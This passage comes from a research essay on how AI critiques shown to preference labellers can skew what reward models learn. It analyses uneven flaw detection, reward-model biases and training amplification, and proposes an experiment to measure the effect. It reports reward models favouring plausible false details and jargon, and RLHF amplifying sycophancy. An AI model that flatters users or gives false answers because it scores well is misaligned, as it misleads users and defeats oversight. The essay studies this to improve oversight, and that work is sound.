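This calculation is rough because it combines an average with medians, and the experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition. The researchers' statistical model estimates that GPT-4's reviews had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but within its margin of error they could have about halved or doubled those odds. If the reviews did increase the total found, there would be a smaller loss to explain, or none.

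In another condition of the experiment, by contrast, a short and accurate list of problems does not seem to have stopped developers looking for more. The researchers wrote a review that named every planted problem, about four per program, and presented it as AI output. Developers who received it kept nearly all of its comments and reported an average of 5.6 further problems. Developers working alone reported a similar number of unplanted problems, about 5.7 (7.7 in total, about two of them planted). The further problems tended to be less serious than the planted ones, though, so this is weak evidence about whether developers would have missed an important bug.

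Stopping early does not seem to be the main cause here. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without help and 56 minutes with GPT-4's review, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers working alone commented on a total of 484 different lines of code, compared with 371 for those who had GPT-4's reviews. The developers with GPT-4's reviews apparently spent as long on the task but looked in fewer places, as they would if GPT-4's comments had drawn their attention.

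Comments can also help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some after seeing comments from an earlier review. The comments helped them find certain types of bug. If an AI critique reminds labellers to look for similar flaws, it could help them find some that it leaves out as well as those it mentions. But it would mainly help with the types of flaw that the critic already tends to mention.

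### How labelling differs from reading X-rays

Cancers are rare in screening, and people miss rare targets especially often. *The message matters* cites an estimate that readers miss 20–40% of cancers at first screening and names rarity as one cause. Flaws in AI answers are much more common. Even unaided, the labellers in the summary experiment criticised more than half of the model-written summaries. People who expect flaws have less reason to assume that whatever a critique doesn't flag is fine, so reduced search should be less of a problem in labelling. But the effect doesn't depend on rarity, since half of the patients in the 2004 study had cancer.

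A mammogram reader also needs to find only one cancer to recall a patient, and a second would not change the decision. A labeller comparing two answers has more reason to keep looking, because a flaw in B can outweigh one already found in A. But people often miss a second target after finding the first, an effect Moher and colleagues mention when discussing early stopping. This effect may resemble labelling more closely than the experiments with misplaced circles do, because here the critic's comment on A is true. A labeller who has confirmed one real flaw may feel that the comparison is settled.

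Flaws the critique leaves out may be easier to notice in text than in images. A labeller who reads both functions from start to finish will at least see the line with B's date error, whereas someone reading an image may never look at a faint shadow. But when the flaw is an omission and the critic misses it, nothing in the answer or the critique prompts the labeller to look for it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

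The readers in the trial also had more practice at their task than most labellers have at theirs, since each interpreted at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Labellers might therefore be easier to mislead, but greater skill doesn't guarantee protection. In an exploratory part of the 2008 analysis, correct marks helped the less accurate readers, but the most accurate 10–20% became more likely to misjudge moderately difficult cancers that the software had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may distract such readers.

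The flaws a critic omits are also likely to be harder for people to find than the ones it mentions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that most AI systems caught fewer of the subtle errors planted in scientific papers than of the blatant ones, and even the strongest system missed more than a quarter of the subtlest. Labellers would probably struggle with many of the same errors. If assisted labellers find 80% of the flaws a critique mentions and 30% of those it omits, the gap may exist only because the omitted flaws were subtler.

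## When uneven noticing changes what the reward model rewards

As in the example of the two order functions, a critic can skew labels even if labellers search as carefully as before. The skew matters only if the reward model learns it from the labels and training on the reward model's scores then changes the answers people receive. No known study has followed assisted labels through both steps. The best available evidence comes from a simple calculation and from experiments on other biases in preference labels.

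### How often labellers notice each type of flaw

The calculation is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A labeller can notice a flaw by finding it alone, or by reading about it in the critique and accepting the comment. If these two routes are independent, the labeller overlooks the flaw only when both fail:

$$d = 1 - (1 - k u)(1 - a c)$$

Here $d$ is the chance that an assisted labeller notices a flaw of a given type, and $u$ is the chance that an unaided labeller does. The critic mentions the flaw with probability $c$, and the labeller accepts the comment with probability $a$. Finally, $k$ is the share of their own search that labellers keep up when they have a critique, so at $k = 0.7$ they find 70% as much by themselves as they would without one.

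Suppose missing features and logic errors do equal harm, and unaided labellers notice 40% of each. The critic mentions 80% of missing features but only 5% of logic errors, and labellers accept 80% of its comments. At $k = 1$, labellers overlook 0.6 × 0.36 = 21.6% of missing features and 0.6 × 0.96 = 57.6% of logic errors, so they notice 78.4% of missing features and 42.4% of logic errors.

Now suppose one answer has a missing feature and the other has a logic error. A labeller who notices only one flaw chooses the other answer. A labeller who notices both or neither picks at random, because the flaws are equally harmful. The answer with the logic error then wins with this probability:

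$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_{\text{feature}} - d_{\text{logic}}}{2}$$

| Labels | Missing features noticed | Logic errors noticed | Answer with the logic error wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Critique, full own search ($k = 1$) | 78% | 42% | 68% |
| Critique, reduced own search ($k = 0.7$) | 74% | 31% | 72% |

At $k = 1$ the critic helps labellers notice more flaws of both types, yet the answer with the logic error now wins about two times in three. If labellers also search less on their own, its win rate rises by only four more points. So evidence that labellers keep looking for flaws the critique leaves out would not show that their labels are balanced.

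The bigger concern with labellers searching less themselves is that they can end up noticing fewer logic errors than they would have alone. In this example, that happens once $k$ falls below about 0.94. If the critic never mentioned logic errors, any reduction in labellers' own searching would have this effect. Studies of X-ray readers suggest that $k$ is below 1, but the evidence from text is mixed.

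The formula accounts for critiques helping people detect more flaws and for people searching less on their own. It leaves out false comments and changes in how serious a flaw seems. It also probably overstates how much a critic adds, because it treats detection by the critic and by the person as independent, although both tend to miss the same subtle flaws.

### A critic that corrects an existing skew

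By the same formula, a critic can also make preference labels less skewed. Suppose unaided labellers notice 20% of false statements and 50% of missing features, and the two again do equal harm. An answer with a false statement then beats one with a missing feature 65% of the time. Suppose a critic mentions 60% of false statements and 10% of missing features. If labellers accept 80% of its comments and keep up their own search, they notice 58.4% of false statements and 54% of missing features. The answer with the false statement now wins 48% of the time, close to the correct 50%.

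If $k$ falls to 0.7 in this case, labellers notice 55% of false statements and 40% of missing features, and the answer with the false statement wins 42% of the time. The critic overcorrects, but the win rate is still about half as far from 50% as it was without the critic.

The two examples differ in which flaws the critic points out. A critic makes people's noticing more even when it mostly mentions flaws they overlook, and less even when it favours one of two flaws they notice equally well. The crowdworkers who missed most factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' study would have benefited from a fact-checking critic, but one that mainly listed omissions could have made their labels more lopsided.

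### From labels to scores

A reward model trained on these labels learns a penalty for each kind of flaw. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of three kinds of pair: a sound answer against one with a missing feature, a sound answer against one with a logic error, and an answer with a missing feature against one with a logic error. When one answer is sound, labellers who overlook the other's flaw pick at random. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the first example gives the following penalties, measured in points below the score of a sound answer.

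| Labels | Penalty for a missing feature | Penalty for a logic error |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Critique, $k = 1$ | 1.89 | 1.02 |
| Critique, $k = 0.7$ | 1.74 | 0.72 |

At $k = 1$ both penalties rise, so the reward model better distinguishes sound answers from flawed ones. But it penalises missing features almost twice as heavily as logic errors that do the same harm. At $k = 0.7$ the penalty for logic errors is lower than it would have been without a critic. If penalties are additive, an answer with two logic errors would lose 1.44 points and outscore one with a single missing feature.

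These penalties are compromises, because no set of scores fits the labels exactly. At $k = 1$, labellers prefer a sound answer to one with a logic error 71% of the time, and they prefer an answer with a logic error to one with a missing feature 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they should then prefer the sound answer to the one with a missing feature 84% of the time, but they actually do so 89% of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that such conflicts generally arise when people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others.

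The compromise can even put answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, the first answer is the best of three and the third is the worst. In every pair, most labellers choose the better answer. But they notice the second answer's advantage over the third much more readily than the first answer's advantage over either. The fitted scores then rank the second answer above the first. A critic could cause this by pointing out the third answer's flaw in one comparison and leaving it out in another.

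Xing also distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because an important difference is hidden. Labellers split almost evenly in both cases, and a Bradley–Terry reward model treats both as a small difference in quality. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only measure the split more precisely. The main danger when a critic leaves out a serious flaw is therefore that the labels make the flaw look minor.

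Real votes show some sign of such conflicts. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. About 4.2% of the pattern in the votes was circular, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. No set of scores could reproduce this circular part. Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could combining votes from people with different tastes and requests. Xing leaves the effect of AI assistance to future work.

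Ordinary quality checks may not reveal a problem in the labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained small reward models on a public dataset after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 10% lowered the models' accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 points. Reversing 30% left most of the signal intact when those labels were for the clearest choices, but nearly destroyed it when they were for the closest ones.

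Critiques probably change labels most often in close comparisons, where one extra flaw can decide the outcome. Their effect should be milder than that of Wu's reversals, because Wu reversed every selected label and a critique only makes some choices more likely. As with Skywork-Reward-V2, checking the reward model against other AI-assisted labels would not reveal a skew that the model and those labels share.

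### Measuring what a reward model has learned

Researchers can measure how much a reward model rewards or penalises a feature by comparing its scores for a counterfactual pair, which is two answers that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. Comparing ordinary answers is less informative, because an answer with more technical language, for example, may also be longer or more accurate.

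Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewritten versions formed the pair, so both had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same dataset.

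The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. On average across the five features, people mildly disliked having more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model's choices favored it (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for a cause in 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list structure, they favoured it 65.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that reward models may turn such imbalances into much stronger preferences.

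The evidence for exaggeration is strongest for jargon. The labels favoured it only slightly, yet the reward models often chose it when people did not. The reward models also strongly preferred lists, but so did the people who judged the counterfactual pairs. Even for jargon, the imbalance in the labels may not be the cause, because the preference could have come from the language models that the reward models were built on. The reward models may also have chosen answers with jargon for other reasons, such as more detailed content.

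Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used counterfactual pairs to search for biases nobody had listed in advance. They ask a language model to suggest features that high-scoring answers might share. Other language models edit answers to add or remove each feature, and the researchers calculate the average change in score. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model gives higher scores to answers with it but an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers answers without it.

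They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a major benchmark at the time. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 passed a strict test on new requests. One was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. A separate check on questions about invented events found a more worrying preference. Adding plausible false details raised an answer's score by an average of 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. The AI judge preferred the answer with the false details only about 16% of the time.

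Neither study tests how AI assistance affects labels. Skywork-V2-8B comes from the project whose annotators could consult AI models, but Wang and colleagues had no version trained on unaided labels to compare it with, so the biases they found can't be attributed to that help. The AI judge was also used in place of human judges, although the researchers checked by hand that the biases were undesirable.

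The method could be used to test flaws as well as style. An experimenter could take a correct version of the order function, remove the save option from one copy and put the date error into another. The two drops in score would show how heavily the reward model penalises each flaw, and experts could judge whether their ratio matches the flaws' relative harm. To show that critiques caused a mismatch, the experimenter would also need to compare reward models trained on labels made with and without critiques.

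Another experiment does show labels causing a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on about 71,600 preference pairs, after removing examples that contained the formatting under study. The model preferred an answer with a list to the same answer without one 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

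This is strong evidence that a small number of consistent labels can change a reward model. But the added pairs differed only in formatting, and the same style was always preferred, which makes the preference unusually easy to learn. Assisted labels would give a weaker signal, mixed with the other differences between the two answers. A missing feature or a logic error is also harder for a reward model to detect than a bulleted list.

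### How training on the scores widens the gap

Training turns differences in score into differences in how often the final model gives each kind of answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual form of this training, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer $y$ with probability

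$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability before training, $r(y)$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. A small difference in score can become a large difference in behaviour because it appears in the exponent, multiplied by $\beta$.

Suppose a request is so hard that the untrained model never gives a sound answer. Half of its answers are missing a feature and half have a logic error. With the penalties from the first example at $k = 1$, the critic leads labellers to choose the answer with the logic error over the one with the missing feature 68% of the time. Training on those labels at a strength of 3 raises the share of answers with logic errors to 93%. With unaided labels, the share would stay at 50%.

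This does no extra harm if the two flaws are equally bad, because the model has only replaced one with the other. But it does harm if logic errors are worse, as with the faulty invoices in the order example.

Easier requests give a more reassuring result. Suppose 60% of the untrained model's answers are sound, and 20% have each type of flaw.

| After training at a strength of 3 | Missing feature | Logic error |
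|---|---|---|
| Unaided labels | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Assisted labels, $k = 1$ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Assisted labels, $k = 0.7$ | 0.2% | 3.7% |

Both flaws become rarer in every case because sound answers still score highest. At $k = 1$, the model trained on assisted labels makes fewer mistakes of both types than the one trained on unaided labels, even though its mistakes are much less balanced. At $k = 0.7$, it makes more logic errors but fewer mistakes in total. A wider gap between two types of flaw therefore doesn't by itself show that the critic made the final model worse.

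Shapira and colleagues tested the link between scores and behaviour using sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, sycophancy increased on the questions where the scores favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

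The direction of a score gap can therefore predict which way behaviour will change. The test used existing reward models, so it does not show where the gaps came from. It was also about agreement with users, which people may reward for reasons unrelated to what they notice.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing all the steps together, because they trained language models with reward models they had deliberately biased. The trained models used more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger with methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers during training. One such method produced about as much bias in its first round, on 20,000 requests, as a single-round method did on 60,000, and later rounds added more.

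They say this is partly because changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content. Something similar could happen with flaws. Adding a save option may be easier for a language model than handling every date correctly, so a reward model that penalises missing features heavily would encourage the easier improvement.

The risk is greatest when improving one quality worsens another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system that pursues an incomplete goal with limited resources. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every quality missing from its goal falls to its lowest possible level, because lowering those qualities frees resources for the ones the goal includes.

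That is an extreme case, since labellers in the examples above still notice some logic errors. Suppose that completeness and correct logic are equally valuable, and that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a type of limit that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use. A system that weighted them equally would reach a total of 14.1. Weighting them by the penalties at $k = 1$ gives 13.6, a loss of 4%, while ignoring logic altogether gives 10, a loss of 29%. Under a different limit, where each added point of completeness meant losing exactly one point of correct logic, even a slight difference in weight would lead the system to give up all of the logic.

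### What could shrink the gap

Flaws often occur together. If careless answers tend to have both missing features and logic errors, a reward model that mainly penalises missing features will also steer training away from many logic errors. This protection may weaken during training, because the language model can learn to supply the features without becoming more careful. Rewarding extra features could also produce more logic errors, because a function that does more has more places for a bug.

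Most datasets combine labels from several sources, so a bias may affect only some of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out how such a bias would pass through training. Their paper is about labellers under stress and presents a hypothesis without new data, but the arithmetic applies equally to critiques. If a bias shifts the preference by $\delta$ in a fraction $f$ of labels, the average preference shifts by $f\delta$. Collecting more labels in the same proportions leaves that shift unchanged.

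In the example of the hard request, suppose only a fifth of the labels are assisted and the rest are unaided. Training at the same strength then raises the share of answers with logic errors from 50% to 61%, instead of 93%. But mixing in other labels also removes most of the critic's benefits, and it reduces the skew only if those labels are better balanced. Labels from AI raters that overlook the same flaws as the critic would add to the skew.

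Automatic checks can detect flaws regardless of what labellers notice. A test with an order on the last day of the month would catch B's date error every time. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a system that combines scores learned from human preferences with checks of factual accuracy and instruction-following. It outperformed other reward models, but it averaged only 72.5% on reward-modelling benchmarks, and its developers acknowledge that the checks are far from perfect. Checks also cover only what someone has thought to test. They would reduce the skew if they caught flaws that critics leave out, but increase it if they caught the same flaws that critics already point out.

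A language model may also never learn to exploit a bias in its reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the features they found, such as triple spaces, may be too rare in a model's ordinary answers for training to reward them. This is less reassuring for logic errors, because language models already make them without being trained to.

Finally, developers can use counterfactual pairs to correct a reward model as well as to measure it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the losing answer had an exaggerated version of an unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in general performance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports that a similar method made three reward models more resistant to biases while largely preserving their general ability. To correct the skew described here, developers would have to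 plant the flaws that critics leave out, such as date errors, in the losing answers.

The developer would first have to know which flaws those are and how much harm they do. Correcting a penalty that is already about right can introduce an error. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the reward models' preference for lists already matched people's. After the correction, the models' disagreement with people about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

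## An experiment that could measure the skew

To correct a skewed reward model, a developer needs to know which flaws labellers missed because of the critique. No published study appears to have measured this for preference labels, although several have carried out parts of the experiment needed. The main step is to give different labellers the same flawed answer and critique, but delete the comment on the flaw for some of them.

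### Planting the flaws

The experimenters would start with sound answers and plant one flaw in each, as McAleese and colleagues did with code. They would need several types of flaw, such as missing features, false statements and logic errors, and many examples of each, so that one unusually hard example could not determine the result for its type. Some test pairs would contain a flawed answer and a sound one, and others would contain two flawed answers, like the two order functions.

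Labellers should not be able to tell that someone has tampered with an answer. McAleese and colleagues checked this by training models to distinguish altered code from unaltered code, and found that small models struggled. Even well-hidden planted flaws tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, an AI judge scored 0.939 on false statements constructed by the researchers but 0.827 on a set curated by physicians. The experimenters should therefore include some natural errors that experts have found.

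The experimenters would then run the critic on every answer several times and record which flaws it mentions. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a similar test of an AI tool that checks scientific papers. Researchers put 90 mistakes into 15 papers and ran the tool three times on each. Separately, they had people check 316 problems the tool had reported in published papers. In an experiment on preference labels, the repeated runs would show how often the critic mentions each type of flaw. Having people check the critic's comments would let the experimenters delete false ones, which could otherwise change labels for reasons unrelated to what the critic leaves out.

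### Four groups of labellers

The experimenters would randomly assign labellers to four groups that judge the same pairs. The target flaw is the one whose detection they want to measure. In the table, it is B's date error, and the percentages are invented.

| Group | What labellers see with the two functions | Labellers who notice the date error |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | Nothing else | 40% |
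| Trivial comments | True but unimportant remarks, as long as the full critique | 38% |
| Comment removed | A comment on A's missing save option | 32% |
| Full critique | Comments on the missing save option and the date error | 86% |

If the critic missed a target flaw, the experimenters could write the comment themselves. Tufano and colleagues did this for their complete code reviews, then had ChatGPT reword the comments to look like its own.

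Labellers would submit their choice of answer before listing the flaws they had noticed and saying how serious each one seemed, because asking earlier would prompt them to look for flaws. Being asked about flaws could still make them search harder on the next pair, so a random subset of each group should never be asked. If that subset's choices differ from those of the other labellers, the question is changing the labels.

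### What each comparison isolates

The difference between the no-critique group and the comment-removed group, 8 points here, measures the effect of people searching less for flaws themselves when they have a critique. Both groups judge the same flaw, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap, as it could in a study that compared flaws a critique mentions with flaws it omits.

The trivial-comments group shows how much of this loss comes from having something extra to read, which here is 2 of the 8 points. The other 6 would come from the content of the critique, for example because labellers feel they have finished once they have confirmed a real flaw.

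Added detection is the 54-point difference between the full-critique group and the comment-removed group. The 46-point difference between the full-critique group and the no-critique group understates it, because that figure is net of the loss from reduced search.

These figures also imply that a critic must mention more than about 15% of the flaws of a given type to do more good than harm. At that rate, a gain of 54 points on the flaws it mentions balances a loss of 8 points on all flaws of that type. If it mentions 5% of logic errors, labellers notice about 35% of them, fewer than the 40% they would notice alone. If it mentions 80% of missing features, and labellers respond to both types in the same way, they notice about 75% of those.

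Deleting a comment also makes the critique shorter. To check whether length matters, the experimenters could replace the deleted comment with a trivial one in half of the pairs. The remaining comments should describe different types of flaw from the deleted comment, because a comment on one flaw can remind people to look for others like it.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, found strong evidence of such reminders. Developers reviewed a code change with three bugs, two of them of the same type. Some developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment on one of those two. In one code change, the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 developers who saw it, 13 found the second bug of that type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not.

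Their result for the remaining bug is the closest published equivalent of comparing the comment-removed group with the no-critique group. Fourteen of the 21 developers who saw the comment found that bug, and so did 14 of the 17 who did not. We would expect a difference in this direction if the comment made developers search less themselves, but one of this size could easily be chance. In another code change, with a more familiar type of bug, the comment made no clear difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs. Their experiment was too small to support the claim about distraction, because reliably detecting a fall from 14 in 17 to 14 in 21 would take about 120 people in each group.

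### Keeping the groups comparable

Labellers in the comment-removed group might learn that the critic misses serious flaws and begin to check more carefully, just as people in the experiment with circled letters searched longer when the circles were usually wrong. To prevent this, the experimenters could scatter the test pairs among a larger number of ordinary pairs with unaltered critiques, so that the critic seems about equally reliable in both groups.

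Having each labeller work with critiques for a while and then without them would be cheaper, but the first stage could affect the second. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 199 people classified images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. Half of them saw an AI's suggestions, which were always wrong for one kind of sample and right for the rest. They misclassified 35% of that kind of sample, compared with 6% for people working alone. Everyone then classified more samples without suggestions. Those who had seen the AI's suggestions still got 18% of that kind wrong, compared with 5% for the others.

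Each labeller should therefore stay in one group until the main comparison is over. All four groups should then label a final set of pairs without critiques. If labellers from the comment-removed group still found fewer target flaws than those who had never had a critique, some of the skew would persist even in unassisted labels. The after-effect might be weaker than in Vicente and Matute's experiment, because people can learn a false rule from wrong suggestions but nothing so definite from a missing comment.

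The order of the two answers can also influence which one a person chooses. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) randomised the order of each pair when it had people compare AI-written replies with real users' replies. The experimenters should do the same, and also vary the order of the comments within each critique.

The people who set the answer key should not see the critiques. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows how much this could matter. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with deliberately wrong ones. Overall, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale, and they were fairly good at recognising the wrong scores.

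However, the adjudicator who set the correct scores had read the AI's commentary. The AI's average error was 0.55 points by those scores, but 0.85 by a consensus of the ratings people gave before seeing its output. The adjudicator may have been right to agree with the AI in some cases, but the difference is large enough to change how good an assistant looks. Dong and colleagues therefore treat the consensus as the main standard. Their study is among the recent ones closest to the four-group experiment, but they planted wrong advice instead of removing good advice, and every rater worked alone first and with the AI second.

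One set of judges would decide whether each labeller's notes describe the target flaw, without knowing which group the labeller was in. Experts who had seen no critiques would separately rate how harmful each flaw is. Two experts are probably too few. When Tufano and colleagues asked two experienced developers to rate the severity of coding issues on a three-point scale, they seldom disagreed by two points, but their overall agreement was only 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

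Finally, the experimenters should preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, main comparisons and rules for excluding participants before they collect data. Beck and colleagues preregistered their study of emissions figures. Exclusion rules matter particularly here. Spadini and colleagues kept only 85 of the 243 people who opened their experiment, and counted a review as serious if the developer had written a comment or spent more than five minutes on it. If critiques make some labellers give up early, a rule like this could remove the people who show the effect.

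### How many judgements it would take

Suppose 40% of unaided labellers notice a target flaw, and the experimenters want to detect a fall to 32%. By convention, they might accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. The number of judgements needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

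where $p_1$ is 0.40, $p_2$ is 0.32 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.36. This gives about 564 judgements per group.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but one labeller's judgements tend to resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by a number called the design effect. If each labeller judges $m$ pairs and the correlation between their judgements is $\rho$, the design effect is $1 + (m - 1)\rho$. With 11 pairs per labeller and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1.5, which raises the requirement to about 850 judgements per group. Beck and colleagues used a design effect of 1.25 when they calculated that they needed at least 2,750 participants. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that shared working conditions can also make different labellers' judgements resemble each other, which reduces the effective sample further.

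Repeated use of the same flaws causes a similar problem. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI code-review systems on eight cases, running each system three times per case. One system found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If all 24 runs were independent, the probability of a difference this large by chance would be 0.017. When Kwon allowed for the repeats within each case, the probability rose to 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. All groups in the four-group experiment judge the same flaws, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. But the experimenters would still need many different flaws to draw conclusions about a whole type of flaw. They would also need a statistical model that accounts for differences between flaws as well as between labellers.

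The sample size of 850 judgements per group covers only one type of flaw. Testing four types in four groups would take 13,600 judgements. At ten dollars each, which is at the high end of Lambert's estimates, they would cost $136,000. The ordinary pairs mixed in would cost extra, but a developer could also use those labels for training.

Measuring the skew takes a larger sample because it means comparing critiques' effects on two types of flaw, and the difference between two effects has about twice the variance of one. An experiment would therefore need about 1,700 judgements per flaw type in each group to detect that critiques reduce people's own search for logic errors by 8 points more than their search for missing features.

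Collecting only the choices would be simpler but would require far more judgements. If labellers who miss the flaw pick at random between the flawed answer and a sound one, a fall in detection from 40% to 32% lowers correct choices only from 70% to 66%. Detecting that smaller change would take about 2,130 independent judgements per group instead of 564.

### Estimating flaws that nobody found

When flaws occur naturally, the experimenters do not know how many there are. They can estimate the number roughly with capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), researchers have also long applied it to software inspection, treating the defects that each inspector finds as one "capture".

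Suppose unaided people find 40 valid flaws in a set of answers, the critic finds 60, and 24 of these are the same. The critic has found 24 of the people's 40, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all flaws, its 60 finds imply a total of 100:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 60}{24} = 100$$

Together, the people and the critic found 76 different flaws, which leaves about 24 that neither found. Making this estimate separately for each type of flaw would show what share people and critics notice. The study of AI-written critiques of summaries could not establish this.

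The people must work without the critique. Suppose assisted labellers copied all 60 flaws the critic listed and found 16 others. The estimated total would be 76 × 60 / 60 = 76, which wrongly implies that the labellers found every flaw.

A more serious problem is that people and critics may miss the same flaws. Suppose there are 200 flaws, half of them easy to find and half hard. People find 40 of the easy flaws and the critic finds 60, with 24 found by both. People find 10 of the hard flaws and the critic also finds 10, with only 1 found by both. In total, people find 50 and the critic finds 70, with 25 found by both, which gives an estimate of 140 flaws. The experimenters would conclude that both had missed 45 flaws, when the true number is 105. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) describes the same problem for two people searching for papers for a literature survey. If some papers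 are much harder to find than the rest, both searchers will seem to have found most of the papers.

In this example, separate estimates for easy and hard flaws would both be correct, since 40 × 60 / 24 and 10 × 10 / 1 both equal 100. The experimenters could approximate this by grouping flaws by type and apparent difficulty. But the estimate for hard flaws would depend on a single shared find, and a second would reduce it to 50. Grouping also wouldn't help them count flaws that neither people nor critics can find. In Litvak's test, for example, comparing the AI reviewers' finds would not have revealed the seven planted errors that all of them missed.

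The bias could depend on the type of flaw. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best AI judges detected only 25–37% of the omissions planted in clinical notes. Physicians in a comparable study, who could not see the source document, caught about a quarter to a third. If people and AI tend to miss the same omissions, capture–recapture will undercount omissions more than other flaws and make both seem better at catching omissions than they are.

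Invented flaws raise the estimate instead. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have a similar problem, because an error in reading a sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody captures again. If the critic in the first example also reported 10 flaws that did not exist, the estimate would rise from 100 to 117. Experts would have to check every reported flaw before the experimenters counted it.

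More people would make the estimate more reliable. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable results. The experimenters could also test the method on their planted flaws, whose number they know, to see how far each estimate falls short. In software engineering, Briand and colleagues ran such a test on four documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. The shortfall would probably be larger for natural flaws, which tend to be less clear-cut.

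### Training a reward model on each group's labels

The four groups label the same pairs, so the experimenters could train a separate reward model on each group's labels and attribute consistent differences between the models to the critiques. They should start every reward model from the same language model and repeat the training with several random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. They could then measure each reward model's penalties with new counterfactual pairs and compare those penalties with the experts' ratings of harm.

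If labellers search less for flaws that a critique leaves out, the reward model trained on the comment-removed group's labels should penalise the target flaws less than the model trained on unaided labels. The model trained on the full-critique group's labels should penalise them most. If it penalises them no more than the unaided model does, the dataset is probably too small for a reward model to learn from these flaws, and finding no difference between the comment-removed and unaided models would be weak evidence against a skew. The experimenters could improve their chances of detecting a difference by planting hundreds of flaws of each type and collecting only a few labels per flaw, because reward models need varied examples.

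In practice, the critic would mention some flaws and miss others, so none of the four groups sees exactly what a labeller would see. The experimenters could recreate that situation without collecting more labels. They would use the full-critique group's labels for each flaw the critic mentioned in the initial test, and the comment-removed group's labels for each flaw it missed. Training a reward model on this combination would show the critic's overall effect, including any benefit from the flaws it finds.

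*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes a simpler comparison of labeling methods. Labels that AI raters produced under human guidance agreed more with the project's reference labels than labels that people made without AI help, especially on questions with an objective answer. This is evidence that AI can improve labels on average. But the comparison did not separate types of flaw, and annotators had AI help when they made the reference labels.

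### What existing data could show

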